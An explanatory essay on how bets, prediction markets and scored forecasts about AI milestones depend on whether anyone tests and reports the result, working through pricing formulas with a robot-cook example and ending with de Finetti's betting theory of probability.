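# Whether bets and forecasts on AI milestones get checked: verification, resolution and the value of a wager

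## From an AI capability to a paid bet

A bet on an AI milestone is a wager on whether AI systems will achieve a stated thing, such as a gold-medal score at a mathematics olympiad, by a stated date. The payout depends on a ruling by a resolver, which can be a person, panel, platform or voting system. The resolver reads the written conditions (the resolution criteria), looks for evidence, and settles the question as Yes, No or cancelled. This ruling, called the resolution, can differ from the facts if a test costs too much to run, a developer keeps a result private, or the wording does not fit what happened. The side that was right about AI can therefore lose the bet.

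### Odds, prices and scores

In the simplest bet, two people each put up a stake and the winner takes both. Suppose Ana bets $100 that AI will reach some milestone before 2029, and Ben bets $300 that it will not. The odds are 3 to 1 against, which means Ana wins three dollars for each dollar she risks. Her stake is a quarter of the $400 pot, so she breaks even on average if AI has a 25% chance of reaching the milestone in time. If she thinks the chance is 40%, she expects to gain 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60. If Ben thinks it is 10%, he expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300, which is also $60.

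A prediction market divides the same bet into shares. Each share pays $1 if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No. Ana could make her original bet by buying 400 shares at 25 cents each, risking $100 to receive $400 if the question resolves Yes. The price moves until buyers and sellers balance, and people commonly read a price of 25 cents as a 25% probability.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when that reading is sound. In their main model each trader has wealth *y* and a belief *q* about the chance of a Yes, and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a standard way to describe moderate caution about risk. At a price π the trader wants to hold

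x = y (q − π) / (π (1 − π))

shares, where a negative number means selling. Give Ana and Ben $1,000 each and set the price at 25 cents. Ana wants to buy 800 shares, Ben wants to sell 800, and the market clears at exactly the average of their beliefs. The result holds for any number of traders so long as wealth and belief are unrelated. If richer traders lean one way, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth.

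The economist Charles Manski had objected that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities. In his example, traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have if they disagree even slightly with the price. A price of 33 cents then means only that about a third of traders put the chance above 33%, and their average belief could be quite different. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that this is the extreme case. They find that when traders are ordinarily cautious and their beliefs are moderately spread, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is widest near $0 and $1, so a 3-cent price is less reliable as a probability than a 50-cent one.

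Their contract pays when the event occurs, but a real share pays when the resolver rules Yes. The share's price is therefore at best the probability of that ruling, and converting it to the probability of the milestone requires another formula.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, takes no stakes. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the platform combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. After a question resolves, it scores each forecaster with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by entering the probability they believe. Its Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so a forecast of 50% always scores 0. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the case of someone who believes the chance is 80%. Entering 80% scores +68 on a Yes and −132 on a No, for an expected score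 of +28. Entering 90% lowers the expected score to +21. Here too, forecasters are scored on the ruling, so someone who is sure of the milestone but doubts that anyone will check it does best by entering a lower probability.

### Six steps and a robot cook

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once suggested sending a machine into a random kitchen to make coffee. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) discusses this test among ways to measure machine intelligence. Suppose Ana bets Ben that before 1 January 2029 a robot will cook a hot meal in a kitchen it has never entered. Once a robot has that ability, six steps are needed before Ana is paid.

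1. The capability exists. If no robot can cook in a strange kitchen, Ana ought to lose. Suppose instead that by June 2028 a company has built one that can.
2. Someone tests it. The company sells its robot to hospitals, where it carries linen. Unless somebody has a reason to put it in front of a stranger's stove, nobody learns what it can do.
3. The result becomes public. One evening an engineer takes the robot to a friend's flat, and it makes an omelette. Nobody films it, and the company publishes nothing about what its staff try after hours.
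4. The result fits the wording. Suppose the engineer tells the story in an interview. The robot had spent twenty minutes mapping the flat before it lit the stove, so Ben says the kitchen was no longer new to it. He also says an omelette is not a meal. Real bettors get stuck here too. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 nobody could say quite what "regularly sell" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it.
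5. The resolver rules. Ana and Ben had named a mutual friend. The friend searches for a video for ten minutes, finds none and rules No.
6. The loser pays. Even after a Yes, Ben may have spent the $300, or may dispute the ruling. A market can avoid this by collecting the stakes at the start, which ties the money up until the bet pays. That period is the lock-up.

A bet that an AI will reach a milestone may not pay out even if the AI reaches it, because several later steps must also succeed. If testing, publication, a fit with the wording and a correct ruling each have an 80% chance once the step before has succeeded, a robot that really can cook leads to a Yes only 41% of the time. The chance that the question resolves Yes, given that the milestone was reached in time, is the verification probability, *v*. A question can also resolve Yes when the milestone was not reached, for example if a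 hidden operator steers the robot in a promotional video and the resolver believes the video. The chance of a Yes without the milestone is the false-Yes probability, *f*.

### Clauses and defaults

How many of these steps matter depends on what the resolution criteria require. A feasibility clause is met if a system could do the task, whether or not anyone has tried:

> "Yes if, on 1 January 2029, some existing robot could cook a hot meal in a kitchen new to it."

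The unfilmed omelette satisfies this, and so would the same robot if it had never left the hospital, but the resolver would have trouble finding out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used a still looser version in its survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, should it choose to. For broader questions about machines outperforming people, it told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." That works in a survey, where nobody has to rule on whether a milestone has been met, but grading such forecasts afterwards is harder. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* attempts this for 32 milestones and describes working out when AI first achieved something as "hard and subjective".

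A demonstration clause is met only if a system has done the task and someone has reported it:

> "Yes if, before 1 January 2029, a published video or news report shows a robot cooking a hot meal in a kitchen new to it."

Under this wording the omelette counts for nothing until somebody publishes evidence of it. A declaration clause goes further and is met only if a named institution says so:

> "Yes if, before 1 January 2029, the National Robotics Society announces that a robot has passed its kitchen test."

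The (invented) society is then the resolution source, the publication or institution whose statement the resolver must follow. The resolver can rule in a minute by reading one web page. But if the society has dissolved, or its annual March announcement comes after the deadline, the answer may be No regardless of what robots can do. Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a particular source states from questions that use the source as an approximation to the truth, and concedes that the wording often doesn't make clear which kind a question is. Unless the question's text forbids it, the platform's staff try to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent.

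A default rule governs what happens if nobody checks. Usually it is No:

> "If no qualifying report appears by the deadline, this question resolves No."

Ana then loses her $100 although neither she nor Ben knows what robots can do. The alternative is annulment, which cancels the question:

> "If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the bet is off and both sides take back their stakes."

Ana gets back $100 and Ben $300, and each has lost only the use of the money in the meantime. On Metaculus, nobody is scored on a cancelled question. The platform labels the question Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, and Annulled if the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that failed. Criteria with no written default tend to have one in practice, because a heavy burden of proof or a need for a lot of research makes a question more likely to resolve No, as Metaculus points out.

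Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) say in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that roughly 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. They also hired an expert to check 100 questions written by their own software, and three needed annulling because data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted one data series, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the figure. Most of their questions concern regulation, markets, courts and diplomacy, where somebody usually publishes an answer. Neither rate is much of a guide to questions about what an AI system can do.

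### Why AI milestones are prone to breaks

Resolving an ordinary question takes minutes. The expert whom Bosse and colleagues hired took 13 minutes on average, and under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* the platform rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes, unless it judges the question important enough. Testing an AI system also costs money. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and roughly $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single run of SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark with images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model compared. For robotics, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites $4,936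 for testing six models on 1,800 episodes of LIBERO-10, which runs in simulation and so avoids the cost of a real kitchen.

A large developer would hardly notice such sums, but Ana and Ben's pot is only $400, and neither would spend several times that to learn who had won. They also can't count on the price dropping if they wait. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running a model is getting cheaper while benchmarking as a whole is getting more expensive. It also reports that some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, even though the average price there has held roughly steady.

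Funding for tests doesn't help if outsiders have no access to the system. A developer may keep a finished model in-house for months, when only its own staff can test it and only the company can decide whether to publish the results. Someone who bet that a milestone would be reached by December can lose even if a model reached it in November, because the model wasn't released until February. Coverage is patchy even after release. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) warns that many public leaderboards are not regularly updated and may omit new models, and that the available scores may be incomplete or selectively reported.

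Benchmarks can also become less useful as they age. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest level observed, that it no longer separates them. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 were saturated, including 42.9% of those under two years old and 54.5% of those over five. That difference is modest and not statistically significant, although age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together. A saturated benchmark can still settle a bet. If the criteria require a score of 90% and a model gets 95%, the answer is Yes, and the task may really be solved. But testers may move on to newer benchmarks before the deadline, or scores may rise because the test material has leaked into training data. Eighteen months after publishing SWE-bench Verified,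 OpenAI called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another benchmark, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A five-year bet made when the benchmark was published would still have had three and a half years to run.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed test. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess this without an ever-growing set of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which measurable stand-in for the term is used. When researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a 2023 model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, so even full access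 to the model and an unlimited testing budget would not have settled a bet on it.

Forecasts also shift with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differing definitions. In a survey of researchers, Grace and colleagues found a large gap, which they could not explain, between the answers to two similar questions. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

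In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Sempere (2023) sees two unattractive ways to handle such terms: let forecasters talk about slightly different things, or spend a great deal of effort on a precise definition. Metaculus advises authors to break a vague question into several specific, testable ones. For AI, that often means naming a benchmark, which costs money to run and is useful only for a short time.

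## What a bet is worth when its condition may not be checked

Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches the milestone in time, with *v* the verification probability and *f* the false-Yes probability as before. If the default rule is No, the fair price *q* of a Yes share, for a buyer who ignores risk and delay, is

q = pv + (1 − p)f

Say Ana gives the robot cook a 60% chance of existing by the deadline. If it exists, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a good enough report will reach the resolver in time. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 2% chance that a staged video will fool him. A correct Yes then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and a mistaken one has probability 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. A share that pays $1 on Yes is therefore worth 30.8 cents to her. It would be worth 60 cents if the resolver always learned the truth.

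At a market price of 35 cents, Ana should therefore bet on No by selling Yes shares, although she thinks the robot will probably exist. Ben is less optimistic about AI and gives the robot only a 40% chance, but he buys Yes shares because he is sure that such a robot would be widely reported. He sets *v* at 1 and *f* at 0, so he values a share at 40 cents.

Ana doesn't need to know *v* exactly. If she thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely, the share is worth the same to her as if she were sure of 0.5. But she has to average over the cases in which the robot exists, and *v* depends on when it is finished. Someone would have eleven months to film a robot finished in January but only a few weeks to film one finished in December. If the two are equally likely and *v* is 0.8 for the early robot and 0.2 for the late one, the average is 0.5. If no report has appeared by autumn, an early robot has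 become unlikely and Ana should use a figure closer to 0.2.

For unlikely milestones, *f* can matter more than *v*. A guide to writing technical forecasting questions, *best practices*, lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can fail to capture what its author meant. Either can lead to a Yes when the milestone hasn't been reached. With *p* at 2%, *v* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.02, the fair price is 2.96 cents, and about two thirds of that comes from mistaken rulings.

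### From the price back to the milestone

Someone who sees only the price can rearrange the formula to recover *p*:

p = (q − f) / (v − f)

With Ana's numbers this gives (0.308 − 0.02) / (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.6. Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it with the test's sensitivity (the chance that it detects a true case) in place of *v*, and one minus its specificity (the chance that it flags a healthy person) in place of *f*. The estimator fails when these two chances are equal, because a positive result is then as likely for the healthy as for the sick. Likewise, if a Yes ruling is equally likely whether or not the milestone is reached, the price carries no information about the milestone.

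Long before that point, the answer depends heavily on the reader's guess at *v*. For a price of 30.8 cents and *f* at 0.02:

| Reader's guess at *v* | Inferred *p* |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 103% |

A reader who can only place *v* between 0.4 and 0.7 can only infer that the chance of the milestone is between 42% and 76%. The guess at *f* matters less here. With *v* at 0.5, raising *f* from 0 to 0.10 lowers the inferred *p* from 62% to 52%.

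The formula also magnifies small errors in the price, because it divides them by *v* − *f*. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) matched equivalent contracts across ten prediction markets and found that their prices differed by 2–4% on average, mostly because traders could not cheaply exploit the gap. With Ana's figures, a three-cent price difference between two markets becomes a six-point difference in the inferred *p*.

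The 103% is impossible, so at least one input is wrong. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) makes a similar complaint about disease surveys, where the estimator often gives a negative prevalence and treats the test's accuracy as known when researchers have only estimated it. Medical researchers can at least try a test on people whose condition they know from other evidence. To estimate *v* the same way, someone would have to count the milestones that AI reached but nobody reported.

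The inversion also assumes that traders have read the resolution criteria, and it can make the estimate worse if many haven't. Suppose everyone puts the robot's chance at 60%, but traders with half the money read only the headline and value the share at 60 cents, while the rest value it at 30.8 cents. If the price settles at the wealth-weighted average of 45.4 cents, a reader who applies the formula gets 90%, which is further from 60% than the uncorrected price is.

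### When an unchecked bet is cancelled

Ana and Ben could agree instead that they will call the bet off if nobody checks. A buyer who pays *q* for a share then receives $1 after a Yes, nothing after a No, and *q* back after an annulment. The average return is P(Yes) + P(annulled) × q, and the price is fair when this equals *q*. Solving for *q* gives

q = P(Yes) / (1 − P(annulled))

This is the chance of a Yes among the bets that stand.

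Suppose that if the robot exists, the chances are 50% Yes, 40% annulment and 10% No, the last because the resolver may reject a genuine report. If it doesn't exist, the chances are 2% Yes and 98% No. The overall chance of Yes is still 0.308. The chance of annulment is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the fair price is 0.308 / 0.76, or about 40.5 cents. The extra ten cents come from refunds in cases that would have paid nothing under a No default.

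The price remains well below 60 cents, partly because bets are called off only if the robot exists. This removes many of the cases in which Ana was right about AI, so the chance that the robot exists is only 47% among the bets that stand.

The bias can also make the price too high. Suppose the bet is annulled unless a robot takes an official kitchen test, and companies enter a robot only when they expect it to pass. If no robot can cook, there will usually be no test. Suppose the chances are 50% Yes and 50% annulment if the robot exists, and 2% Yes, 8% No and 90% annulment if it doesn't. With a 60% chance that the robot exists, the fair price is 0.308 / 0.34, or 90.6 cents. A reader who took that price as the chance that the robot exists would overestimate it by about 30 points.

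In every row below, *p* is 0.6, *v* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.02:

| Annulment with the milestone | Annulment without it | Fair price | Chance of the milestone if the bet stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30.8¢ | 60% |
| 40% | 0% | 40.5¢ | 47% |
| 40% | 40% | 51.3¢ | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 90.6¢ | 88% |

When annulment is equally likely either way, the bets that stand are a fair sample, and the price differs from *p* only because of mistaken rulings. Otherwise a reader needs both annulment rates to recover *p*. Writing *a*₁ for the rate with the milestone and *a*₀ for the rate without it,

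p = (q(1 − a₀) − f) / (v − f + q(a₁ − a₀))

Some markets don't give refunds. On Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based prediction market, bets ordinarily resolve to Yes, No or "unknown," which pays 50–50, according to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026). If the result is "unknown," a share pays 50 cents regardless of what its owner paid for it, so the fair price of a Yes share is P(Yes) plus half of P(unknown). If "unknown" replaced annulment in the official kitchen test, the share would be worth 63.8 cents instead of 90.6.

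### Paying for the test

So far Ana has taken *v* as given, but she may be able to raise it by paying for a test. If she holds *n* shares and the test costs *c*, which she must pay before she knows the answer, it is worth buying when

n × p × Δv > c

where Δ*v* is the increase in the verification probability. The factor *p* is there because a test can't produce a correct Yes if there is no robot. With 1,000 shares, *p* at 0.6 and a test that lifts *v* from 0.5 to 0.9, her limit is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = $240. What she originally paid for the shares makes no difference. If an engineer had told her in confidence that the robot works, *p* would be close to 1 and the limit close to $400.

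A test may also lower *f* by exposing a staged video that would have won her the bet. If it cuts *f* from 0.02 to zero, she loses 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.02 = $8 in expected winnings, and her limit drops to $232.

Under this formula, each share justifies spending 24 cents on testing. Ana's original 400 shares would justify $96, which is less than the $163 median for one run of SWE-bench Verified. She would need about 680 shares to justify that run, and more than 3,300 to justify the $800 cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks. Anyone else who holds Yes shares gains from her test without paying for it.

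A test is worth less to Ana if an unchecked bet is annulled instead of resolved as No. If she paid 40.5 cents a share and an annulment refunds that, a test that leads to a Yes gains her 59.5 cents a share instead of a dollar. With 1,000 shares, the most she should pay for the test falls from $240 to about $143.

Δ*v* is also zero if the resolver does not accept the test. On the play-money market Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve Yes if either of two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader asked who was going to run OpenAI's o3-mini model on the 2024 problems, since results could be in "within the week". Another objected that the AI had to have been built before the olympiad. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad. A perfect score on the 2024 problems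 would therefore not have settled the bet, though it might have changed traders' estimates of *p*.

### What a scored forecaster should enter

Metaculus scores forecasts against its own ruling, which its *Rules for Competitions* leave to its sole discretion, so a forecaster there should enter the probability that Metaculus will rule Yes. For Ana, that is 30.8%. If she instead enters 60%, her true belief about robots, her Baseline score will be +26 after a Yes and −32 after a No, for an expected score of −14. Entering 30.8% would score −70 after a Yes and +47 after a No, for an expected score of +11. If Metaculus might annul the question, she should enter the probability of a Yes given that it doesn't, because annulled questions earn no score. In the earlier example that is 40.5%, the same as the fair price with refunds.

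AI questions are sometimes annulled. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), a question about a long-running Turing test competition, as Ambiguous. The median forecast from its five forecasters was July 2031.

A reader who sees a forecast of 31% can't tell how likely the robot is. The same figure fits a 29% chance of the robot with certain checking, a 60% chance with *v* at 0.5, or a 90% chance with *v* at 0.34. If the forecast rises to 45% next month, robots may have improved, or somebody may have offered to pay for a test. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that in markets where token holders vote on disputed outcomes, the price combines beliefs about the event with beliefs about the ruling, and casual readers can't separate the two.

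On Ana's figures, there is still a 43% chance that the robot exists after a No ruling, so the ruling is less informative than one might expect. Forecasters who enter 31% on many such questions will look perfectly calibrated, because 31% of the questions will resolve Yes, even though AI will have reached the milestone in 60% of cases.

A platform that knows *v* and *f* can change the scoring rule so that forecasters do best by entering *p* itself. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do this when only a noisy version of the truth is available and its error rates are known. Let S(r, 1) be the ordinary score for a forecast *r* when the milestone has occurred, and S(r, 0) the score when it has not. The platform instead awards

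after a Yes: [(1 − f) S(r, 1) − (1 − v) S(r, 0)] / (v − f)

after a No: [v S(r, 0) − f S(r, 1)] / (v − f)

These adjusted scores, averaged over the resolver's errors, equal the scores a forecaster would get from a resolver who always knew the truth. Take the Brier score 1 − (r − y)², where *y* is 1 if the milestone occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 60% ordinarily scores 0.84 if *y* is 1 and 0.64 if *y* is 0. With *v* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.02, the adjusted scores are about 1.05 after a Yes and 0.63 after a No. Ana expects 0.76 on average, the same as if someone were certain to check. Entering 31% would lower her expected score to 0.67.

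*v* is hard to know. If the platform believes it is 0.7 when Ana believes it is 0.5, her best entry becomes 42%, the figure the inverse formula gives for that mistaken *v*. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes estimating the error rates from all participants' predictions across many questions. That is harder for AI milestones, where each question may have its own test, its own developer and its own reasons for silence.

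### What forecasters do about it

Some forecasters consider whether a condition will be checked when they set their odds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants. One question was when a single AI system meeting four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The institute and Hadshar published extracts from the teams' written reasoning. One team thought that the first system able to do all this would be capable of much more, so proving that it could win the game "might not be top priority". Another wrote that the question might not resolve if researchers chose a different game. A third raised the possibility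 that advanced AI would change the world too radically for anyone to carry out the tests.

Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-run questions, gave a median date of 2060, and the experts gave 2046. The published reasoning doesn't show how much later doubts about testing made these dates, so readers can't work out when the forecasters expected the capability itself.

Yudkowsky did separate *p* from *q*, and gave a figure only for *p*. When he learned that an olympiad challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest, he called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said that his figure of more than 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

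Traders give rougher accounts. A trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, another Manifold market, bought No because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement and the requirement for one unified system. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a trader says he bets on the question and his reading of it together, and accepts the loss when that reading is wrong. He was replying to someone who pointed out that when a trader asks the question's author for clarification, everyone else gets the answer too.

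*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes AI agents that trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market. The researchers dropped a market whose resolution rule was underspecified, and they expect such rules to become rarer as platforms mature. Dropping the market keeps its unclear rule from distorting the agents' results, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a forecast on a subject where most questions have underspecified rules.

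A commenter on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* argues that it would be fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute, since people can price in much of the uncertainty. That may well protect traders, but it doesn't help readers, who see the lower price without the reason for it. Traders can also get the adjustment badly wrong. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on US action in Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation would not meet the criteria, but the ruling went the other way. A standard statistical test classed No buyers as unskilled, although they were responding to public information about an ambiguous condition. The paper reports no known method for separating uncertainty about the criteria from informed trading on the event.

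No existing measurement of rulings gives *v* for AI milestones. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) reports that traders formally challenged 0.31% of the proposed outcomes in 529,408 resolved Polymarket markets with a usable dispute history. In a larger set of 802,863 markets, 0.4% ended 50–50, void or in some other unusual way. Most of these markets are about things that someone measures anyway. Nearly 343,100 of the larger set are about whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall in a 15-minute window. A dispute rate also leaves out the main danger for Ana, because if nobody tests the robot and the question resolves No by default, there may be nothing to dispute.

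The human check by Bosse and colleagues comes closer, because it shows errors in both directions. Out of 100 questions, their AI resolver wrongly resolved one as Yes and another as No, and it missed two annulments. If about 29 of the 100 deserved a Yes, as in their full set, that suggests a *v* of roughly 0.97 and an *f* of 0.01 or 0.02. Each figure rests on a single error, and the system had already discarded questions it rated as unresolvable. The expert also judged whether the published evidence met the written criteria, so the check would not reveal an achievement that a company had kept private.

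### Can good wording make *v* close to 1?

One might object that these problems all come from careless drafting. Rethink Priorities observes that, more commonly, a question has only a low probability of becoming ambiguous, through edge cases or unexpected events, and a writer who anticipates those can lower it further. If the wording is good enough, *v* should be close to 1, *f* close to 0, and the price a fair guide to the milestone.

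Precise criteria can reduce arguments about whether an omelette is a meal, but they usually require more evidence, which somebody has to produce. Suppose Ana and Ben accept any news report of a robot cooking a hot meal in a kitchen new to it. If the robot exists, there might be a 70% chance of such a report and an 80% chance that their friend accepts it, which makes *v* 0.56. They then tighten the bet to require that an independent laboratory film the robot cooking three named dishes within an hour, in a kitchen its maker has never seen, and publish the unedited film. Their friend would now accept a qualifying film 98% of the time, but the chance that any laboratory makes one is perhaps 30%, so *v* drops to 0.29. If *f* also falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and *p* stays at 0.6, the fair price drops from 35.6 cents to 18 cents.

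The tournament question shows the same trade-off. It specified the game and a limit on playing time, and the teams worried that no one would run that particular test.

Mahrous' data partly support both sides. Markets with at least one clause for edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among markets with such clauses, the odds were lower when the clauses covered more contingencies. Mahrous suggests that rule writers add the clauses when they foresee trouble, and that fuller coverage may then help, though the data show only associations. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute.

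The source of the answer mattered too. Traders disputed 0.08% of the markets that took their result from an automated price feed, against 1.01% of those with no identifiable source. A price feed is published whether or not anyone has bet on it. However carefully a bet is worded, an author who wants *v* near 1 for an AI milestone needs a test that someone has already committed to run and publish, on systems whose developers have agreed to take part.

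## What betting odds mean for claims that may never be verified

Ana gives the robot cook a 60% chance of existing, but she would pay only 30.8 cents for a Yes share. On one standard account of probability, these two numbers can't differ, because the strength of a person's belief is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet on it. *The subjective theory* traces this account to Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, who developed it independently in the 1920s.

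### Belief as a price

Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, describe de Finetti's version as a game. A bookmaker names a price *p* between 0 and 1 for a claim. A gambler then picks a stake *S*, gains S(1 − p) if the claim is true and loses Sp if it is false. She may pick a negative stake, which makes her the seller. The bookmaker must quote a price for every claim and accept every bet, and the sums are small, so that a dollar won matters as much as a dollar lost. Since he can't control which side she takes, he should name the price at which he would be equally happy with either, and that price is his degree of belief.

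Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell $1 bets at the prices he quotes, and he quotes 50 cents for "it will rain tomorrow" and 30 cents for "it will not rain tomorrow". A gambler can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1 whatever the weather, so the bookmaker loses 20 cents. If he quotes 60 and 50 cents instead, she can sell him both for $1.10 and pay out $1, so he loses 10 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a bookmaker is safe from Dutch books exactly when his prices obey the laws of probability, which require the prices of a claim and its denial to sum to $1.

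The proof works only if every bet settles. The gambler is certain to profit from her two bets on rain because somebody will see tomorrow whether it rains, and one of the bets must then pay.

### De Finetti's condition

De Finetti used the word "event" only for claims where the two sides of a bet have agreed in advance what would verify or disprove them. *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought* quotes a 1937 passage in which he called a notion "only a word without meaning" until people know how to verify statements that use it. His model was Einstein, who had used light signals to give a practical meaning to the idea that two distant things happen at the same time.

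Flaminio and colleagues consider a bet that a particular number of raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter, where the bookmaker and the gambler agree that nobody can ever find out. They conclude that the only coherent price is zero, because anyone who pays more is certain to lose the money. The same is true of a bet on the denial, so the two prices sum to zero. Berkovitz argues instead, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, that bets on unverifiable claims never conclude, so nobody loses anything on them and coherent prices can't be told from incoherent ones.

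The disagreement is about when the bettors pay. If the buyer pays at the start and the bet never settles, any positive price is a sure loss, but if both sides pay only at settlement, even an absurd price costs them nothing. A market makes much the same choice when it decides whether bets it can't resolve default to No or are annulled.

Observation can confirm some claims but cannot refute them. Flaminio and colleagues give the example of a claim that a certain computer program will eventually stop. If it stops, people can see that it has, but if it runs forever, no amount of watching will show this. They assume that if the program never stops, nobody can ever know this, and their scheme then assigns the claim no price. This assumption is too strict, because programmers can prove that some programs loop forever. Still, many claims are easier to confirm than to refute. For example, a film of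 a robot cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen would show that a robot can do this, but repeated failures would not show that no robot can.

Requiring verification also loosens the rules of probability for pairs of claims that nobody can check together. *The World According to de Finetti* (Berkovitz, 2012) applies this to measurements in quantum mechanics. For a simpler example, suppose a cook prices bets that pay $1 on "this egg would taste good boiled" and "this egg would taste good fried" at 80 cents each. The ordinary rules then require a price of at least 60 cents for a bet on both. But nobody can boil and fry the same egg, so a bet on both never settles, and a cook who prices it at 40 cents faces no sure loss.

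De Finetti wrote that the notion of verifiability is often vague, and he never defined it, so it is unclear how strict he meant to be. Berkovitz thinks he probably had in mind claims that people could verify in principle. Ana's claim about her robot meets that standard even if the robot only ever carries linen, because somebody could test it at a stove. Her 60% then counts as a probability. But bets can guarantee her a loss only if they settle, and a bet on the robot won't settle until somebody runs the test.

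### Bets that pay only on discovery

Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, reworks the betting argument for people who may never find out whether a claim is true. The idea comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who pointed out that a bettor generally cares whether people will discover that a claim is true, not just whether it is true. Weatherson's example is a pair of bets, one on each side of whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. A criminal jury acquitted Simpson and a civil jury found him liable, so if one takes the Californian legal system literally, the probability that he did it is above one half but short of certainty. Each bet pays $1 plus interest at the market rate, which compensates for any wait. It might still make sense to quote less than 50 cents for each bet, because the truth may never come out.

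The argument has six premises:

1. A bet on A becomes worth $1 when people come to know A. The truth of A is not enough.
2. People may never come to know A, and may never come to know not-A.
3. Bettors reason well and pay honestly. If a bet on B has won and B entails A, a bet on A has won too.
4. A bet on "A or B" wins only if a bet on A wins or a bet on B wins.
5. A person values a bundle of bets at the sum of what she would pay for each.
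6. She is incoherent if she values one bundle above another that is sure to pay at least as much.

Premise 4 makes the difference. In classical logic "A or not-A" is true whatever happens, so a bet on it ought to be worth $1 straight away. Under premise 4 it pays nothing until somebody learns which of the two is true. Weatherson shows that a person is coherent in this sense exactly when her prices follow the laws of probability for intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not automatically true. Those laws keep additivity:

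price(A) + price(B) = price(A or B) + price(A and B)

If B is not-A, the last term is zero. The two prices still add up to the price of "A or not-A", but that price no longer has to be $1.

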